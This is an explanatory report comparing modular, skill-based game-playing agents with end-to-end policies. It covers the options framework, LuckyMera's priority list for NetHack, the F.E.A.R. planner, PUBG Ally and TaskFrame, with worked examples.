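# Modular Game-Playing Agents Built from Skills, Compared with End-to-End Policies

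## What a skill is, and two ways to build a game-playing agent

A game-playing agent is a program that plays a game by choosing its own moves. Researchers have built such agents for chess, Atari games, real-time strategy games and open worlds such as Minecraft. Most designs lie between two patterns. A modular agent has a set of separate skills and a controller that selects which skill runs next. A skill is a named routine, such as "fight the nearest monster", "eat" or "explore this level". An end-to-end policy, also called monolithic, is a single network, trained as a whole, that maps observations of the game to key presses.

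The choice between a modular agent and an end-to-end policy matters most in long games. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026), a successful game of NetHack, a dungeon game, takes tens to hundreds of thousands of turns, and any one of them can end the run.

### A dungeon game in the terms of reinforcement learning

In a dungeon game, for example, a hero explores a grid of rooms and corridors. Each turn, the hero can step in one of eight directions, pick something up or eat. A staircase somewhere on the level leads down to the next. The *state* is everything true of the game at that moment, including monsters behind closed doors. The *observation* is the part of the state the player can see, perhaps one lit room and the contents of a pack. A *primitive action* is the smallest move the game accepts, here one step or one command. The *reward* is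 a number the player receives after each action, say 1 for reaching a new level and 0 otherwise.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. Its *value* in a state is the expected total reward from following it from there on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward two steps after that counts as 0.81.

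In reinforcement learning, an agent searches for a high-value policy by trial and error. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it just took a little towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest estimate for the new state. Estimates for actions that lead directly to a reward become accurate first, followed by those for earlier actions.

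Imitation learning needs no reward because it trains a network to copy the recorded actions of a human or a program. In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that imitation and trial and error have different weaknesses. Imitation passes on the uneven skill of the people recorded, and the recordings often don't show which keys were pressed. Trial and error needs a well-designed reward and a great deal of fresh play, and it can fit a policy too closely to its training conditions. Recordings help by showing purposeful play in parts of a game that random actions take a long time to reach.

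### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) formalizes a skill as an *option*, which has three components. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the mathematical name for the kind of game just described.) The start set lists the states in which the option may begin. The internal policy picks primitive actions while the option runs. The stopping rule gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. For "eat" in the dungeon, the start set contains every state with food in the pack, so having food is a precondition. The internal policy issues the commands to select and eat the food, and the stopping rule ends the skill when the meal is over.

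A skill's components don't have to be trained. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), notes that each one can be a neural network or ordinary code. When the game hides part of its state, the components have to use the history of observations instead of the full state. Cupiał and colleagues define their NetHack skills this way. Their skills stop when the job is done or when something unexpected happens, such as the hero losing health.

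A primitive action also fits the definition: it is an option that always lasts one step. A controller can therefore choose from a menu that mixes the two. Sutton and colleagues proved that a game with a fixed set of options is itself a well-formed decision problem, in which actions take varying amounts of time, so the usual methods of planning and learning still apply. The best value a controller can reach with its menu satisfies this equation:

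V(s) = max E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′) ]

Here s is the state in which the controller has to choose, and the maximum is taken over the options whose start set contains s. The chosen option takes k primitive actions, receives rewards r₁ to rₖ, and stops in state s′. V(s′) is the best value obtainable from s′. E is the average over the game's randomness, which can change k, the rewards and s′.

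The factor γᵏ discounts the value of a skill's final state more the longer the skill lasts. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the hero can either fetch some gold or take the stairs. Fetching the gold takes four steps, gives a reward of 5 on the last step and ends in a state worth 10, so its value is 0.729 × 5 + 0.6561 × 10, or about 10.2. Taking the stairs takes two steps, gives no reward and ends in a state worth 12, so its value is 0.81 × 12, or about 9.7. The controller should therefore choose the gold, even though the stairs lead to a better state.

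### What decomposition saves

A game of 20,000 primitive actions becomes 800 decisions if skills last 25 steps on average. Skills can also reduce the number of rounds needed for planning. Sutton and colleagues computed the value of every cell in a grid of four rooms, round by round, for a goal in one of the hallways. Correct values spread outwards by one cell per round with single steps, whereas every cell had an accurate value after two rounds with skills that walk to a hallway. Using skills also saves money when the controller is a language model, because each decision is a paid call. Cupiał and colleagues measured 5.1 times fewer calls per game with skills than with primitive actions.

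Skills help exploration even more. If only one sequence of ten moves leads through a corridor with traps, and each move can go in eight directions, there are 8¹⁰ (1,073,741,824) possible sequences. A hero moving at random finds the right one about once in a billion tries. A skill that walks safely to the staircase reduces the whole sequence to a single choice, and a controller choosing at random among ten skills picks it one time in ten. But someone has to write or train that skill first, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a good set of skills can take more data and computation than solving the task without skills.

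Long games are hard to learn even when the learner doesn't need to explore. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two buttons each, where the wrong button sends the player back to the start. The training data covered the whole lock evenly, so exploration wasn't needed. They compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 steps of actual reward before relying on its own estimate. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version deteriorated faster. It trains each estimate on a neighbouring one, so errors accumulate along the row.

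The same group then trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robot tasks. Four standard methods failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving a series of cubes. Enlarging the network to 591 million parameters was not enough to master it. Splitting the policy into two networks, one that proposes subgoals and one that reaches them, produced the first successes on this task.

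This is good evidence that horizon length is an obstacle, but weaker evidence for skills themselves, because summing 64 steps of reward also shortens the horizon, and an end-to-end policy can use that technique unchanged. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies three ways that shortening the horizon can make it impossible to determine the best policy from recorded data.

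### What fixed skills cost

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, which presents a method for dividing a task into a hierarchy of subtasks, illustrates the drawback with a small maze. A robot in the left-hand room must reach a goal in the right-hand room, and every move earns a reward of −1. Two doorways connect the rooms. The upper one is two moves from the goal, and the lower one is six. The robot has a skill called Exit, whose only objective is to leave the left room as fast as possible.

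Suppose the robot starts two moves from the lower doorway and four from the upper. Exit takes the lower doorway, and the trip takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves. An agent that chose every step itself would use the upper doorway and take 4 + 2 = 6 moves. No controller can avoid the two extra moves if Exit is the only skill it can call in that room. The best policy over a fixed set of skills can therefore be worse than the best policy overall.

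Dietterich distinguishes two standards of success. A set of skills is *recursively optimal* if each skill is the best for its own subtask, given the skills it calls. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the same hierarchy earns more reward. The eight-move trip meets only the recursive standard, because a policy whose Exit skill used the upper door would fit the same hierarchy and earn more.

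One repair is to give Exit a penalty of 2 for finishing at the upper door and 6 for finishing at the lower. Exit then picks the upper door, but the programmer has to guess those numbers, and they are wrong as soon as the goal moves. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes the same trade-off. A skill that uses only information about its local surroundings is easier to generalise because it ignores whatever comes after it, but this is also why Exit takes the wrong door.

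In other cases, some of the loss comes from always running a skill to its end. To recover this part, Sutton and colleagues let the controller check at each step whether continuing the current skill is worth less than choosing again, and switch if it is. They proved that this never lowers the value of a policy over fixed skills, and that it raises the value from any state where an interruption might occur. The check takes little computation because planning has already produced the values it compares.

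Their demonstration had an agent cross an open space using seven skills, each of which walks straight to one landmark. The trip took 600 steps when the agent completed every skill it started. With interruption, the agent cut the corners and took 474 steps. The best possible path takes 425, so interruption saved 126 of the 175 extra steps.

Interruption would not help the robot in the maze, which has no better skill to switch to. Adding all the primitive actions to the robot's choices would restore the best overall policy in principle, but it would also bring back the larger search, and Dietterich notes that options may then even slow learning down. Interruption is also less safe while the skills are still being trained. Klissarov and colleagues describe how an agent can learn to stop every skill after one step, which effectively leaves it with no skills.

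### The case for each design

Supporters of modular agents compare skills to software libraries. Klissarov and colleagues observe that most large software projects would be infeasible without higher-level languages, even though assembly language gives a programmer the finest control over a machine. They concede that primitive actions can always express the best policy, but argue that learning it is often intractable in a large, realistic environment. An agent with skills explores through purposeful sequences of actions, and can trace a good or bad outcome to a few decisions instead of thousands of key presses. It can reuse a skill such as opening doors in the next task. A person can also understand and correct a plan such as "reach the stairs, descend to the first floor". Cupiał and colleagues add that skills written as code have names and readable implementations that a programmer can test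 and change.

Supporters of end-to-end policies argue that a fixed menu of skills can only take possibilities away, because primitive actions can express anything that skills can. Klissarov and colleagues themselves give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, where a flexible low-level policy might have found the right push and jiggle. The best-known evidence on this side is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019. OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally expected long time horizons to require something new, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, and concluded that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit". *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports that the system played hour-long games without any built-in hierarchy of action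 sequences, and that its knowledge carried over to changed versions of the game environment. The system made between seven and eight decisions a second, with a discount factor of about 0.99984 per decision, so a reward ten minutes away still counted roughly half as much as an immediate one.

OpenAI limited its conclusion to training with sufficient scale and a reasonable way of exploring, and its own training used thousands of graphics processors for months. The result shows that long games do not require hierarchy. It does not show which design does better with less computing power, which is the more pressing question for most people building agents.

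### A range of designs

Few real systems sit at either extreme. Their position depends on where their skills come from, what chooses among them and what training changes. LuckyMera, a NetHack agent, uses a fixed priority list to choose among its skills. Voyager, which Luo and colleagues class as an agent with reusable skills, stores programs that a language model has written for Minecraft. Klissarov and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement in MaestroMotif, where the skills are trained networks and code chooses among them. SHARSA is the two-level method that Park and colleagues built for their robot tasks, and CodeHack is the skill library of Cupiał and colleagues.

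| System | Where the skills come from | What chooses among them | What training changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHack | Programmers | A language model | Nothing, or the language model |
| Voyager | A language model, writing code | A language model | Nothing |
| MaestroMotif | Reinforcement learning | Code written by a language model | The skills |
| SHARSA | Recorded behaviour | A trained network that sets subgoals | Both levels |
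| OpenAI Five | No separate skills | No separate controller | The whole network |

The software between the agent and the game also makes the distinction between the two designs less clear. Some interfaces provide navigation routines or lists of legal actions, while others provide only a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Luo and colleagues point out that the richer interface already contains knowledge that an agent with native controls has to learn for itself. An agent without a skill library can therefore still depend on skills that somebody else wrote, and its score means little without knowing what the interface provided.

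## LuckyMera: a priority list of skills for NetHack

LuckyMera is a software framework for building NetHack agents from skills. Its controller is a short text file that ranks the skills, and the agent always runs the highest-ranked one whose preconditions hold. *LuckyMera* (Quarantiello, Marzeddu and colleagues, 2023) describes both the framework and a finished agent built with it. The name refers to the chimera, a mythical animal assembled from parts of others, and to the Sardinian word for "a lot", because a NetHack player needs a lot of luck.

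### NetHack and MiniHack

NetHack, released in 1987, draws its dungeon in text characters. The player leads a hero down more than 50 levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, then back out and through five very hard final levels to offer it to a god. The game generates new levels for every attempt and death is permanent, so memorising a route is useless and one mistake can waste hours of careful play.

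In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) connected NetHack to standard reinforcement-learning software without changing the game's rules. Their version has 93 primitive actions. Of these, 77 are commands such as eat, kick and pray, and the other 16 move the hero in one of eight directions, either a single step or until the hero meets something. They count the game as solved once an agent wins ten times in a row with randomly chosen heroes. For weaker agents, they recommend comparing the in-game score, which rises with the depth reached, monsters killed, gold collected and items identified.

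The full game mixes so many difficulties that you can't tell from a low score which one defeated the agent. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced MiniHack, a toolkit for making small levels out of NetHack's monsters, objects and rules. A level can be an empty room of five by five cells or a labyrinth with a Minotaur at its centre. By default the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the staircase down and nothing for anything else.

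### How the controller picks a skill

Every LuckyMera skill has a planning method and an execution method. The agent repeats the same loop until the game ends:

1. It reads the current state: the map, the latest message and the hero's statistics.
2. It calls the planning method of the top skill on the list. This method tests the skill's preconditions and makes any preparations the skill needs.
3. If planning fails, the agent tries the next skill down, and so on until one succeeds.
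4. It runs the execution method of that skill, which issues the primitive actions.
5. It returns to step 1 and starts again from the top of the list.

In options terminology, the planning method tests whether the state is in the start set, and the execution method contains the internal policy and the stopping rule. "Planning" here means only checking whether one skill can run now. Unlike the planners in some commercial games, the agent does not search for a sequence of skills that would reach a goal.

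Quarantiello and colleagues give this sample list, from highest priority to lowest:

| Rank | Skill | What the hero does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pray | Asks a god for help in an emergency |
| 2 | Eat | Walks to food visible on the map and eats it |
| 3 | Elbereth | Engraves this word on the floor to scare monsters away |
| 4 | Run | Escapes from enemies that are too strong |
| 5 | Break | Rests to regain health |
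| 6 | Fight | Attacks a nearby enemy, but not pets or passive monsters |
| 7 | Gold | Collects gold visible on the map |
| 8 | StairsDescend | Finds the staircase down and takes it |
| 9 | StairsAscend | Finds the staircase up and takes it |
| 10 | ExploreClosest | Goes to the nearest door or corridor and explores it |
| 11 | Horizon | Walks to the farthest visible cells |
| 12 | Unseen | Explores a part of the map not yet seen |
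| 13 | HiddenRoom | Searches for a hidden room |
| 14 | HiddenCorridor | Searches for a hidden corridor |

Suppose a hero with 10 of 30 health points stands beside a jackal, a weak monster. The exact preconditions in this example are invented. Pray requires health below one seventh, so it fails. Eat fails because the hero isn't hungry. Elbereth requires health below half and a monster in the next cell. Both are true, so the hero engraves the word "Elbereth" and the jackal flees. On the next pass, Pray and Eat fail again, Elbereth fails because no monster is close, and Run fails because the jackal isn't too strong to fight. Break requires health below half and no monster in the next cell, so the hero rests. If the jackal returns once the hero has 15 points, the first five skills fail and the hero fights.

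If Fight moves from sixth place to first and the rest of the list stays the same, the hero attacks the jackal immediately, with 10 health points, and keeps attacking for as long as the jackal stays in reach. The precondition of Pray becomes true at 4 points, but the agent never gets as far as testing it. Moving one line of the file makes a cautious player reckless, without any change to the code of the skills.

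The list also makes the agent's choices easy to explain. The agent runs the first skill whose preconditions hold, so a programmer can check why it skipped each skill higher on the list.

The strategy also depends on each skill's precondition. StairsAscend ranks above all the exploration skills, and a hero who walks down a staircase arrives on the next level's staircase up. If seeing that staircase were enough to trigger StairsAscend, the hero would climb back immediately, come down again, and repeat this forever. The precondition must be stricter, but it is in the skill's code, so the list alone doesn't show when the hero goes back up.

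### One interface for written and trained skills

A programmer adds a skill by extending a base class, a template that requires the two methods but leaves their contents open. More specific templates save repeated work. ReachSkill includes an execution method for walking to a location, so a skill based on it mainly has to choose the destination. HiddenSkill provides methods for finding secret passages.

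Two other components handle low-level work. GameWhisperer combines several game commands into one, because a single action in NetHack often takes more than one key. For example, to eat an apple from the floor, the player issues the eat command and then answers a question with "y". DungeonWalker finds routes with A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the length of the path so far to an estimate of the remaining distance. It always continues from the cell with the lowest sum, so it spends little time on cells that lead away from the target.

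The estimate in DungeonWalker is the octile distance, which counts a diagonal step as √2, or about 1.41, straight steps. For a staircase seven columns and three rows away, it comes to 4 + 3 × 1.41, or about 8.2. But a diagonal step in NetHack takes only one move, so the hero needs just seven. A* guarantees the shortest route only if its estimate never exceeds the number of moves actually needed, so some of the hero's walks may take a few more moves than necessary.

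A skill can also contain a trained network. Quarantiello and colleagues supply two such skills, both for movement. NeuralWalk uses a network trained by reinforcement learning, and BCWalk uses one trained by imitation. The controller runs both the same way it runs Gold, by calling one method to plan and another to execute.

Position on the list matters more for a neural skill because a network can always produce a move, so without a restrictive precondition it would keep every skill below it from running. RAPH, a hybrid agent from the 2021 NetHack contest, solved this by using its trained fighting network only when a monster was within a set distance (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). Otherwise, RAPH ran the first hand-written skill that fitted the situation.

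### Rules that adjust a network's choices

Hand-written knowledge can also enter inside a neural skill. Quarantiello and colleagues wrote four rules that change the network's action probabilities before the agent draws its next action:

- Do not walk into stone in the next cell.
- Attack an enemy that is close.
- Move to a key that is close.
- Do not repeat the last action.

They state the rules in formal logic but do not give the size of the adjustment. A simple way to make one is to multiply each probability p(a) by a weight w(a), and then rescale the results so that they sum to 1:

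p′(a) = w(a)p(a) / Σ w(b)p(b)

Here a is the action being scored, and the sum runs over all actions b. A weight above 1 favours an action, a weight below 1 discourages it, and a weight of 0 rules it out. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.2 to stepping onto a key, and the key rule has a weight of 4. The new probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8), or 0.5. If the network had given that step only 0.02, the same rule would raise it to about 0.08, so the agent would still usually take an action to which the network gave a high probability.

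In a priority list, by contrast, a higher skill completely displaces a lower one. The softer method of penalizing actions suits rules that are right only most of the time, such as "do not repeat the last action". A mild penalty for repeating can free a network that keeps walking into the same wall, whereas a strict ban would prevent the hero from ever taking two single steps in the same direction.

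### Tests in small rooms

To measure the effect of the rules, Quarantiello and colleagues trained networks on two MiniHack levels with IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. In Room-Ultimate-15x15, the hero must find the staircase in a dark room with monsters and teleportation traps, and can see only the neighbouring cells. In KeyRoom-S5, the hero must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach the staircase behind it. The networks did better with the rules on both levels. *A Study of Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for NetHack* (2023), a master's thesis supervised by LuckyMera co-author Vincenzo Lomonaco, also concludes that adding a rule-based system to neural agents helps during training and improves their final performance.

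The key room is a weak test of what rules make possible. Samvelyan and colleagues had already found that all their standard learning methods solved the small version without rules, but none solved the 15-by-15 version. Showing that rules let a network solve the larger room would have been a more important result. The rule about keys also gives the network part of the solution to that level. Quarantiello and colleagues do not state how many training runs they compared, although Samvelyan and colleagues recommend reporting the median of at least five so that one unusual run doesn't distort the result.

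The imitation experiment used behavioural cloning, one of the simplest forms of imitation learning, which trains a network on pairs of states and expert actions. LuckyMera can record its own games to supply these pairs. Cloning treats each pair as independent, which is a problem in a game because one wrong move can lead to a state that appears in none of the expert's recorded games.

Quarantiello and colleagues trained their clone on Room-5x5, an empty room, and compared it with an agent that moved at random. Each agent played five episodes, with up to 99 steps in each to reach the staircase. The clone succeeded every time, in close to the minimum number of steps. But according to Samvelyan and colleagues, the start and goal in this room never move, and no two cells of a five-by-five room are more than four moves apart. A network that had memorised a single route of at most four moves would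 have passed. The experiment confirms that the training software works, but does not show whether the clone could handle a room it had not seen. MiniHack includes a version of the same room with random start and goal positions, which would have tested this.

These experiments also tested the networks on their own, so they don't show whether adding a neural skill to a priority list of hand-written skills improves an agent.

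### The score in the full game

For the full game, Quarantiello and colleagues used the version from the 2021 contest, which changes the hero's role and race between games and allows all 113 keyboard actions. They ordered the skills so that the agent would play cautiously, to maximise its score. The agent scored a mean of 1,046.96 points and a median of 817. By their comparison, this would have placed it sixth, ahead of more than 80% of the competing teams.

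The agent behind this score was almost certainly not a hybrid, although the paper presents LuckyMera as a framework for hybrid agents. The sample list contains 14 hand-written skills and neither of the neural ones. The developers list the same 14 skills on the code's public page, Pervasive AI Lab's *LuckyMera*, and call the agent in hypothetical sixth place a "symbolic agent". An appendix to the paper leaves a little doubt because it describes all 17 available skills, including NeuralWalk and BCWalk, as the ones used for the results, but those results include the MiniHack experiments, which did use networks. The score is therefore evidence about hand-written skills under a fixed ranking.

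The winner's median score was about 5,300, more than six times LuckyMera's. In the NetHack Challenge organisers' final ranking, hand-written bots took the first three places and entries from the neural track took the next three, so LuckyMera's sixth place would have put it behind all three bots and two of the neural entries. It did beat a ready-made network that one team shared during the contest. Hambro and colleagues report that this network averaged about 700 points after less than a day of training on one graphics card.

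The scores are also not fully comparable. The contest organisers used their own machines to run each finalist's submissions on 4,096 games apiece. Küttler and colleagues ask researchers to average over 1,000 unseen games. Quarantiello and colleagues do not say how many games produced their figures, which matters because most heroes die early and a few lucky ones can change an average substantially.

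Both of LuckyMera's figures are below 2,000 points, which the paper treats as the range for a beginner. Quarantiello and colleagues use this range to argue that the best models play about as well as human beginners. But the range comes from the game's rules, not from data on human players. According to the NetHack Wiki's *Beginner* page, the game labels any hero with fewer than 2,000 points (1,000 for a wizard) a beginner and uses the label to make some magical effects harder to identify, so even an expert's hero is a beginner for the first part of every game. For comparison, Hambro and colleagues calculated an average of 6.98 million points from 20,000 winning human games.

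A higher score would not necessarily bring an agent closer to winning. Many contest entrants kept their heroes on the upper levels, where they could collect points from weak monsters and avoid the dangers below. A cautious priority list tuned for score could easily lead to the same behaviour.

### What a fixed ranking cannot express

A priority list ranks skills in the same order in every state, whereas a controller that follows the value equation for options ranks them by their value in the current state. The list accounts for whether a need exists but not how large it is. Gold ranks above StairsDescend, so if Gold's only precondition is that gold is visible, a hero standing next to the stairs will cross the entire level for a single coin. To weigh one need against another, a priority-list controller would have to assign them numbers. AutoAscend, which won the 2021 contest, does this in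 its combat routine by scoring every available action and taking the best.

LuckyMera also doesn't save resources for later. It runs Pray whenever the skill's preconditions hold, regardless of what the hero may need next. The gods of NetHack punish a hero who prays too often, and AutoAscend waits at least 500 turns between prayers for food. A hero who prays to heal a wound may therefore be unable to pray safely when starvation threatens 200 turns later. A player who planned ahead might drink a healing potion instead and keep the prayer.

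Hunger causes a related problem, because Eat only deals with food visible on the map. When none is visible, the skill fails and the agent moves down the list as if the hero were not hungry. No skill on the sample list searches for food. Hambro and colleagues found that contest agents often died while fainting from hunger, and they suggest that staying on the upper levels contributed, because a hero who doesn't explore runs out of food.

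MiniHack's CorridorBattle level shows why looking ahead matters in a fight. A crowd of rats attacks the hero in a room with a narrow corridor nearby. The hero soon dies in the open, where several rats can bite at once, but can kill them one at a time in the corridor. The hero should therefore retreat to the corridor first, a move that makes sense only as part of a plan. On LuckyMera's list, Fight starts as soon as a rat is close, unless one of the five skills above it runs first. Run might take the hero away, but it is meant for escape, and no skill on the list would make the hero turn round at the right spot.

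A programmer can repair each of these faults. A new skill, "retreat to a corridor", could go above Fight with the precondition that several enemies are near. Eat could require that the hero is more hungry than hurt. With enough conditions of this kind, a priority list can reproduce any fixed rule for choosing skills. But Eat's precondition would then depend on the hero's wounds, which previously mattered only to Pray, Elbereth, Run and Break. Anyone who changed one of those skills would have to check Eat as well, and the framework would gradually lose the advantage it was built for, being able to change each skill alone.

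## F.E.A.R. and PUBG Ally: separating planning from execution in commercial games

Commercial game studios ran into the problem of accumulating conditions long before LuckyMera. In the spy game *No One Lives Forever 2*, Monolith Productions gave each of a character's goals its own finite-state machine, a fixed diagram of behaviours and the events that switch between them. Unfit policemen had to stop for breath during a chase, so the programmers added a branch to the chase diagram that all characters shared. After two years of such additions, the diagrams had become a risk to the project's stability, as Orkin recounts in *Three States and a Plan* (2006).

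For its shooter F.E.A.R. (2005), Monolith moved decisions about what characters do into a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The studio had only one AI programmer, and it intended the planner to save that person work by having characters choose the order of their own actions.

### Goals, actions and a three-state machine

A character in F.E.A.R. has a set of goals, each with a priority, and a set of actions such as Attack, Reload and Goto. These actions are skills in the sense used so far, since each one lasts for many frames. The planner looks for a way to satisfy the highest-priority goal and, if it finds none, tries a lower one. Orkin illustrates this with three characters who share the goals Patrol and KillEnemy. The soldier patrols until he sees the player, then shoots. The assassin sticks to a wall, jumps down and punches. The rat has no attack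 action, so it never finds a plan for KillEnemy and keeps patrolling.

The planner works with a simplified picture of the world, a short array of variables such as whether the target is dead and whether the weapon is loaded. Each action lists its preconditions, its effects on those variables and a cost. Here are four actions for a soldier, with invented costs and simplified conditions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
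|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Weapon is loaded | Target is dead | 3 |
| AttackMelee | Soldier is next to the target | Target is dead | 2 |
| Reload | None | Weapon is loaded | 2 |
| Goto | A path exists | Soldier is next to the target | 6 |

F.E.A.R. orders actions using A*, the algorithm that finds walking routes in LuckyMera. Here A* searches through states of the world connected by actions and returns the sequence of actions with the lowest total weight. Some facts, such as whether an escape route exists, take too long to keep up to date, so the planner checks them only when it considers an action that depends on them.

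An *executor* is the part of an agent that turns a chosen skill or plan into primitive actions. In F.E.A.R. it is a state machine with three states. Goto moves the character to a destination, Animate plays an animation, and UseSmartObject is a version of Animate that looks up the animation in the game's database. Orkin writes that three states are enough because "all A.I. ever do is move around and play animations". Each action in the plan selects a state and sets its parameters. Flee, for instance, selects Goto and sets a destination to run to.

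### A soldier with an empty weapon

Suppose the soldier's weapon is empty and the player is across the room. The search is easiest to follow backwards from the goal, which is a dead target. A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. That estimate is 2 for each unmet precondition, because every action in the table costs at least 2.

1. AttackMelee starts at 2 + 2 = 4 and Attack at 3 + 2 = 5, so the search extends AttackMelee first. The soldier has to reach the player, which takes Goto, and the total rises to 2 + 6 = 8.
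2. Attack now has the lowest total. It needs a loaded weapon, which takes Reload, for a total of 3 + 2 = 5.
3. This plan has no unmet preconditions and no alternative is cheaper, so the soldier will reload and then attack.

If the weapon jams and Reload fails, the soldier's working memory, a store of facts that all his goals and actions share, records the failure, and the planner searches again without Reload. Attack is now impossible, so the planner chooses Goto followed by AttackMelee, at a cost of 8. The soldier charges, although no programmer wrote a rule for jammed weapons.

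In Orkin's example of replanning, a soldier tries to open a door that the player is holding shut. He fails, so he replans and kicks it. When that fails too, he replans again, dives through a window and lands close enough to attack by hand.

### What search adds to a check of preconditions

When a skill's precondition fails, LuckyMera skips the skill, while the F.E.A.R. planner searches for another action that would make the precondition true. For LuckyMera's hungry hero, a planner could put a search for food before Eat if the search action had "food in sight" as one of its effects.

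Planning also lets programmers change the code in fewer places. Late in the development of *No One Lives Forever 2*, Monolith decided that characters should switch on the light when they enter a dark room, and the programmers had to revisit the diagram of every goal. In F.E.A.R. they could have written one action, TurnOnLights, and added one precondition to Goto. Every plan involving walking would then have included the light switch where necessary. The team did add a flying drone late in the project by combining the ghost's aerial movement with the soldier's weapons.

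The planner works only if the listed effects are accurate. Monolith built the levels, so it could be fairly sure that Goto would bring a soldier to cover. A NetHack programmer can't promise that exploring will lead to food, and a character whose planner listed food as an effect of exploring might explore until he starved. The array of variables also has room for only one target and one weapon, so separate code chooses both before planning starts, and the planner can't compare shooting one enemy with shooting another. Searching for a plan also doesn't determine which goal to pursue, so a planner alone would not prevent LuckyMera's detour for a single coin.

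According to *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, which draws on the same project, planning for several characters has to share the processor with physics, animation and rendering, so the architecture must distribute the work and cache the results of slow calculations.

Orkin gives a developer's account and does not measure the planner against a state machine. He concedes that older techniques could have produced any single behaviour in the game, and argues only that the combinations of behaviours had become unmanageable. He also acknowledges that players read tactics into the soldiers' movements, which sometimes look like flanking when the soldiers are taking the only available route to cover. To find out why a soldier moved, a programmer has to look at its plan, which is a short list of named actions.

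### PUBG Ally: a language model above a behaviour tree

F.E.A.R. characters can pursue only the goals that programmers gave them. PUBG Ally, an AI teammate for the shooter PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS, also takes spoken requests from the player. Its developer, KRAFTON, opened a public beta on June 17, 2026. NVIDIA, which supplies much of the underlying software, described the design in *How KRAFTON Built PUBG Ally*, a 2026 interview with two members of the team.

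The upper layer is a language model with two billion parameters, small enough to run on the player's graphics card alongside the game. It runs when the player speaks or when something happens in the match. Speech recognition converts the player's words to text. The model then calls observation tools, which each return a short text report on one subject, such as Ally's health and ammunition, the teammate or nearby items. It outputs speech and game actions.

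A behaviour tree, which is a branching structure of conditions and behaviours, carries out the game actions. A priority list is about the simplest form of one. The tree also handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat at the rate of the game's updates, or ticks, so Ally can return fire while the language model is still generating a sentence.

The language model has no fixed schedule. KRAFTON doesn't say how often it runs or how long it takes, but reports that models running in the cloud often responded too slowly. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) gives exact timings for a bot that works at two speeds. Its trained network issues movement commands every 125 milliseconds, or 16 ticks. Hand-written rules turn them into key presses on every tick, reusing the last commands until new ones arrive. The network needs 8 milliseconds per prediction, or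 half a millisecond per tick on average. Movement commands are replaced before they can become very outdated, but an order from a language model may have to last much longer.

KRAFTON guards against stale information by having the model use its tools to read the match again, as a larger model did in the training examples. But an order can also go stale after the model has given it. If Ally sets off to fetch a rifle and an enemy picks it up first, something has to cancel the order, and the developers do not explain what does. F.E.A.R. explicitly lets soldiers abandon squad orders. A coordinator sends orders to groups of soldiers, but each soldier weighs an order against his own goals. If a grenade lands beside him, he may flee, and the squad's manoeuvre fails.

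The developers refined Ally using surveys, comparisons between versions and feedback from more than a thousand players, who valued its responsiveness. They restricted it to one map and one game mode. They report no win rates and do not compare Ally with an ordinary bot, so the interview shows that the design runs on consumer hardware, but not that it plays better.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026) used a language model to choose tactics for characters whose fighting skills came from reinforcement learning. The model picked "Surround" in 83.8% of 2,430 choices, regardless of what the opponent was doing, and this backfired against aggressive opponents. A strategic layer that picks the same tactic so often adds little to the layer below it.

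### TaskFrame: a trained planner and a trained executor

*TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained network for each layer to play Minecraft, an open-world game of mining and building. The planner is a nine-billion-parameter model that reads an image of the game and an instruction, such as collecting logs across a river. It runs once per instruction and writes an ordered list of steps. After writing each step, it produces a special marker, and the system saves the network's internal state at that point as a list of numbers called a goal embedding.

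The second network takes the current step's embedding and about one second of recent images and actions, and chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. Wang and colleagues call it a controller, but it is an executor in this report's terms because the planner has already decided what to do.

F.E.A.R. programmers wrote down which conditions each action needs. TaskFrame's planner has to learn the equivalent from examples in which annotators marked the steps that must come before others. It first imitates the annotated plans and then trains by reinforcement learning on this reward:

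R = 0.3C + 0.7(0.8D + 0.2F)

C measures how close the plan is to the right number of steps. D is the share of necessary orderings that the plan respects. F is the share of the other pairs of steps that appear in the same order as in the recording. If the number of steps is wrong, the term in brackets is zero.

In a four-step plan whose first step must come before the other three, swapping the last two steps changes only a customary order and lowers the reward from 1 to 0.95. Swapping the first two breaks a necessary order, which makes the plan impossible, and lowers the reward to 0.81.

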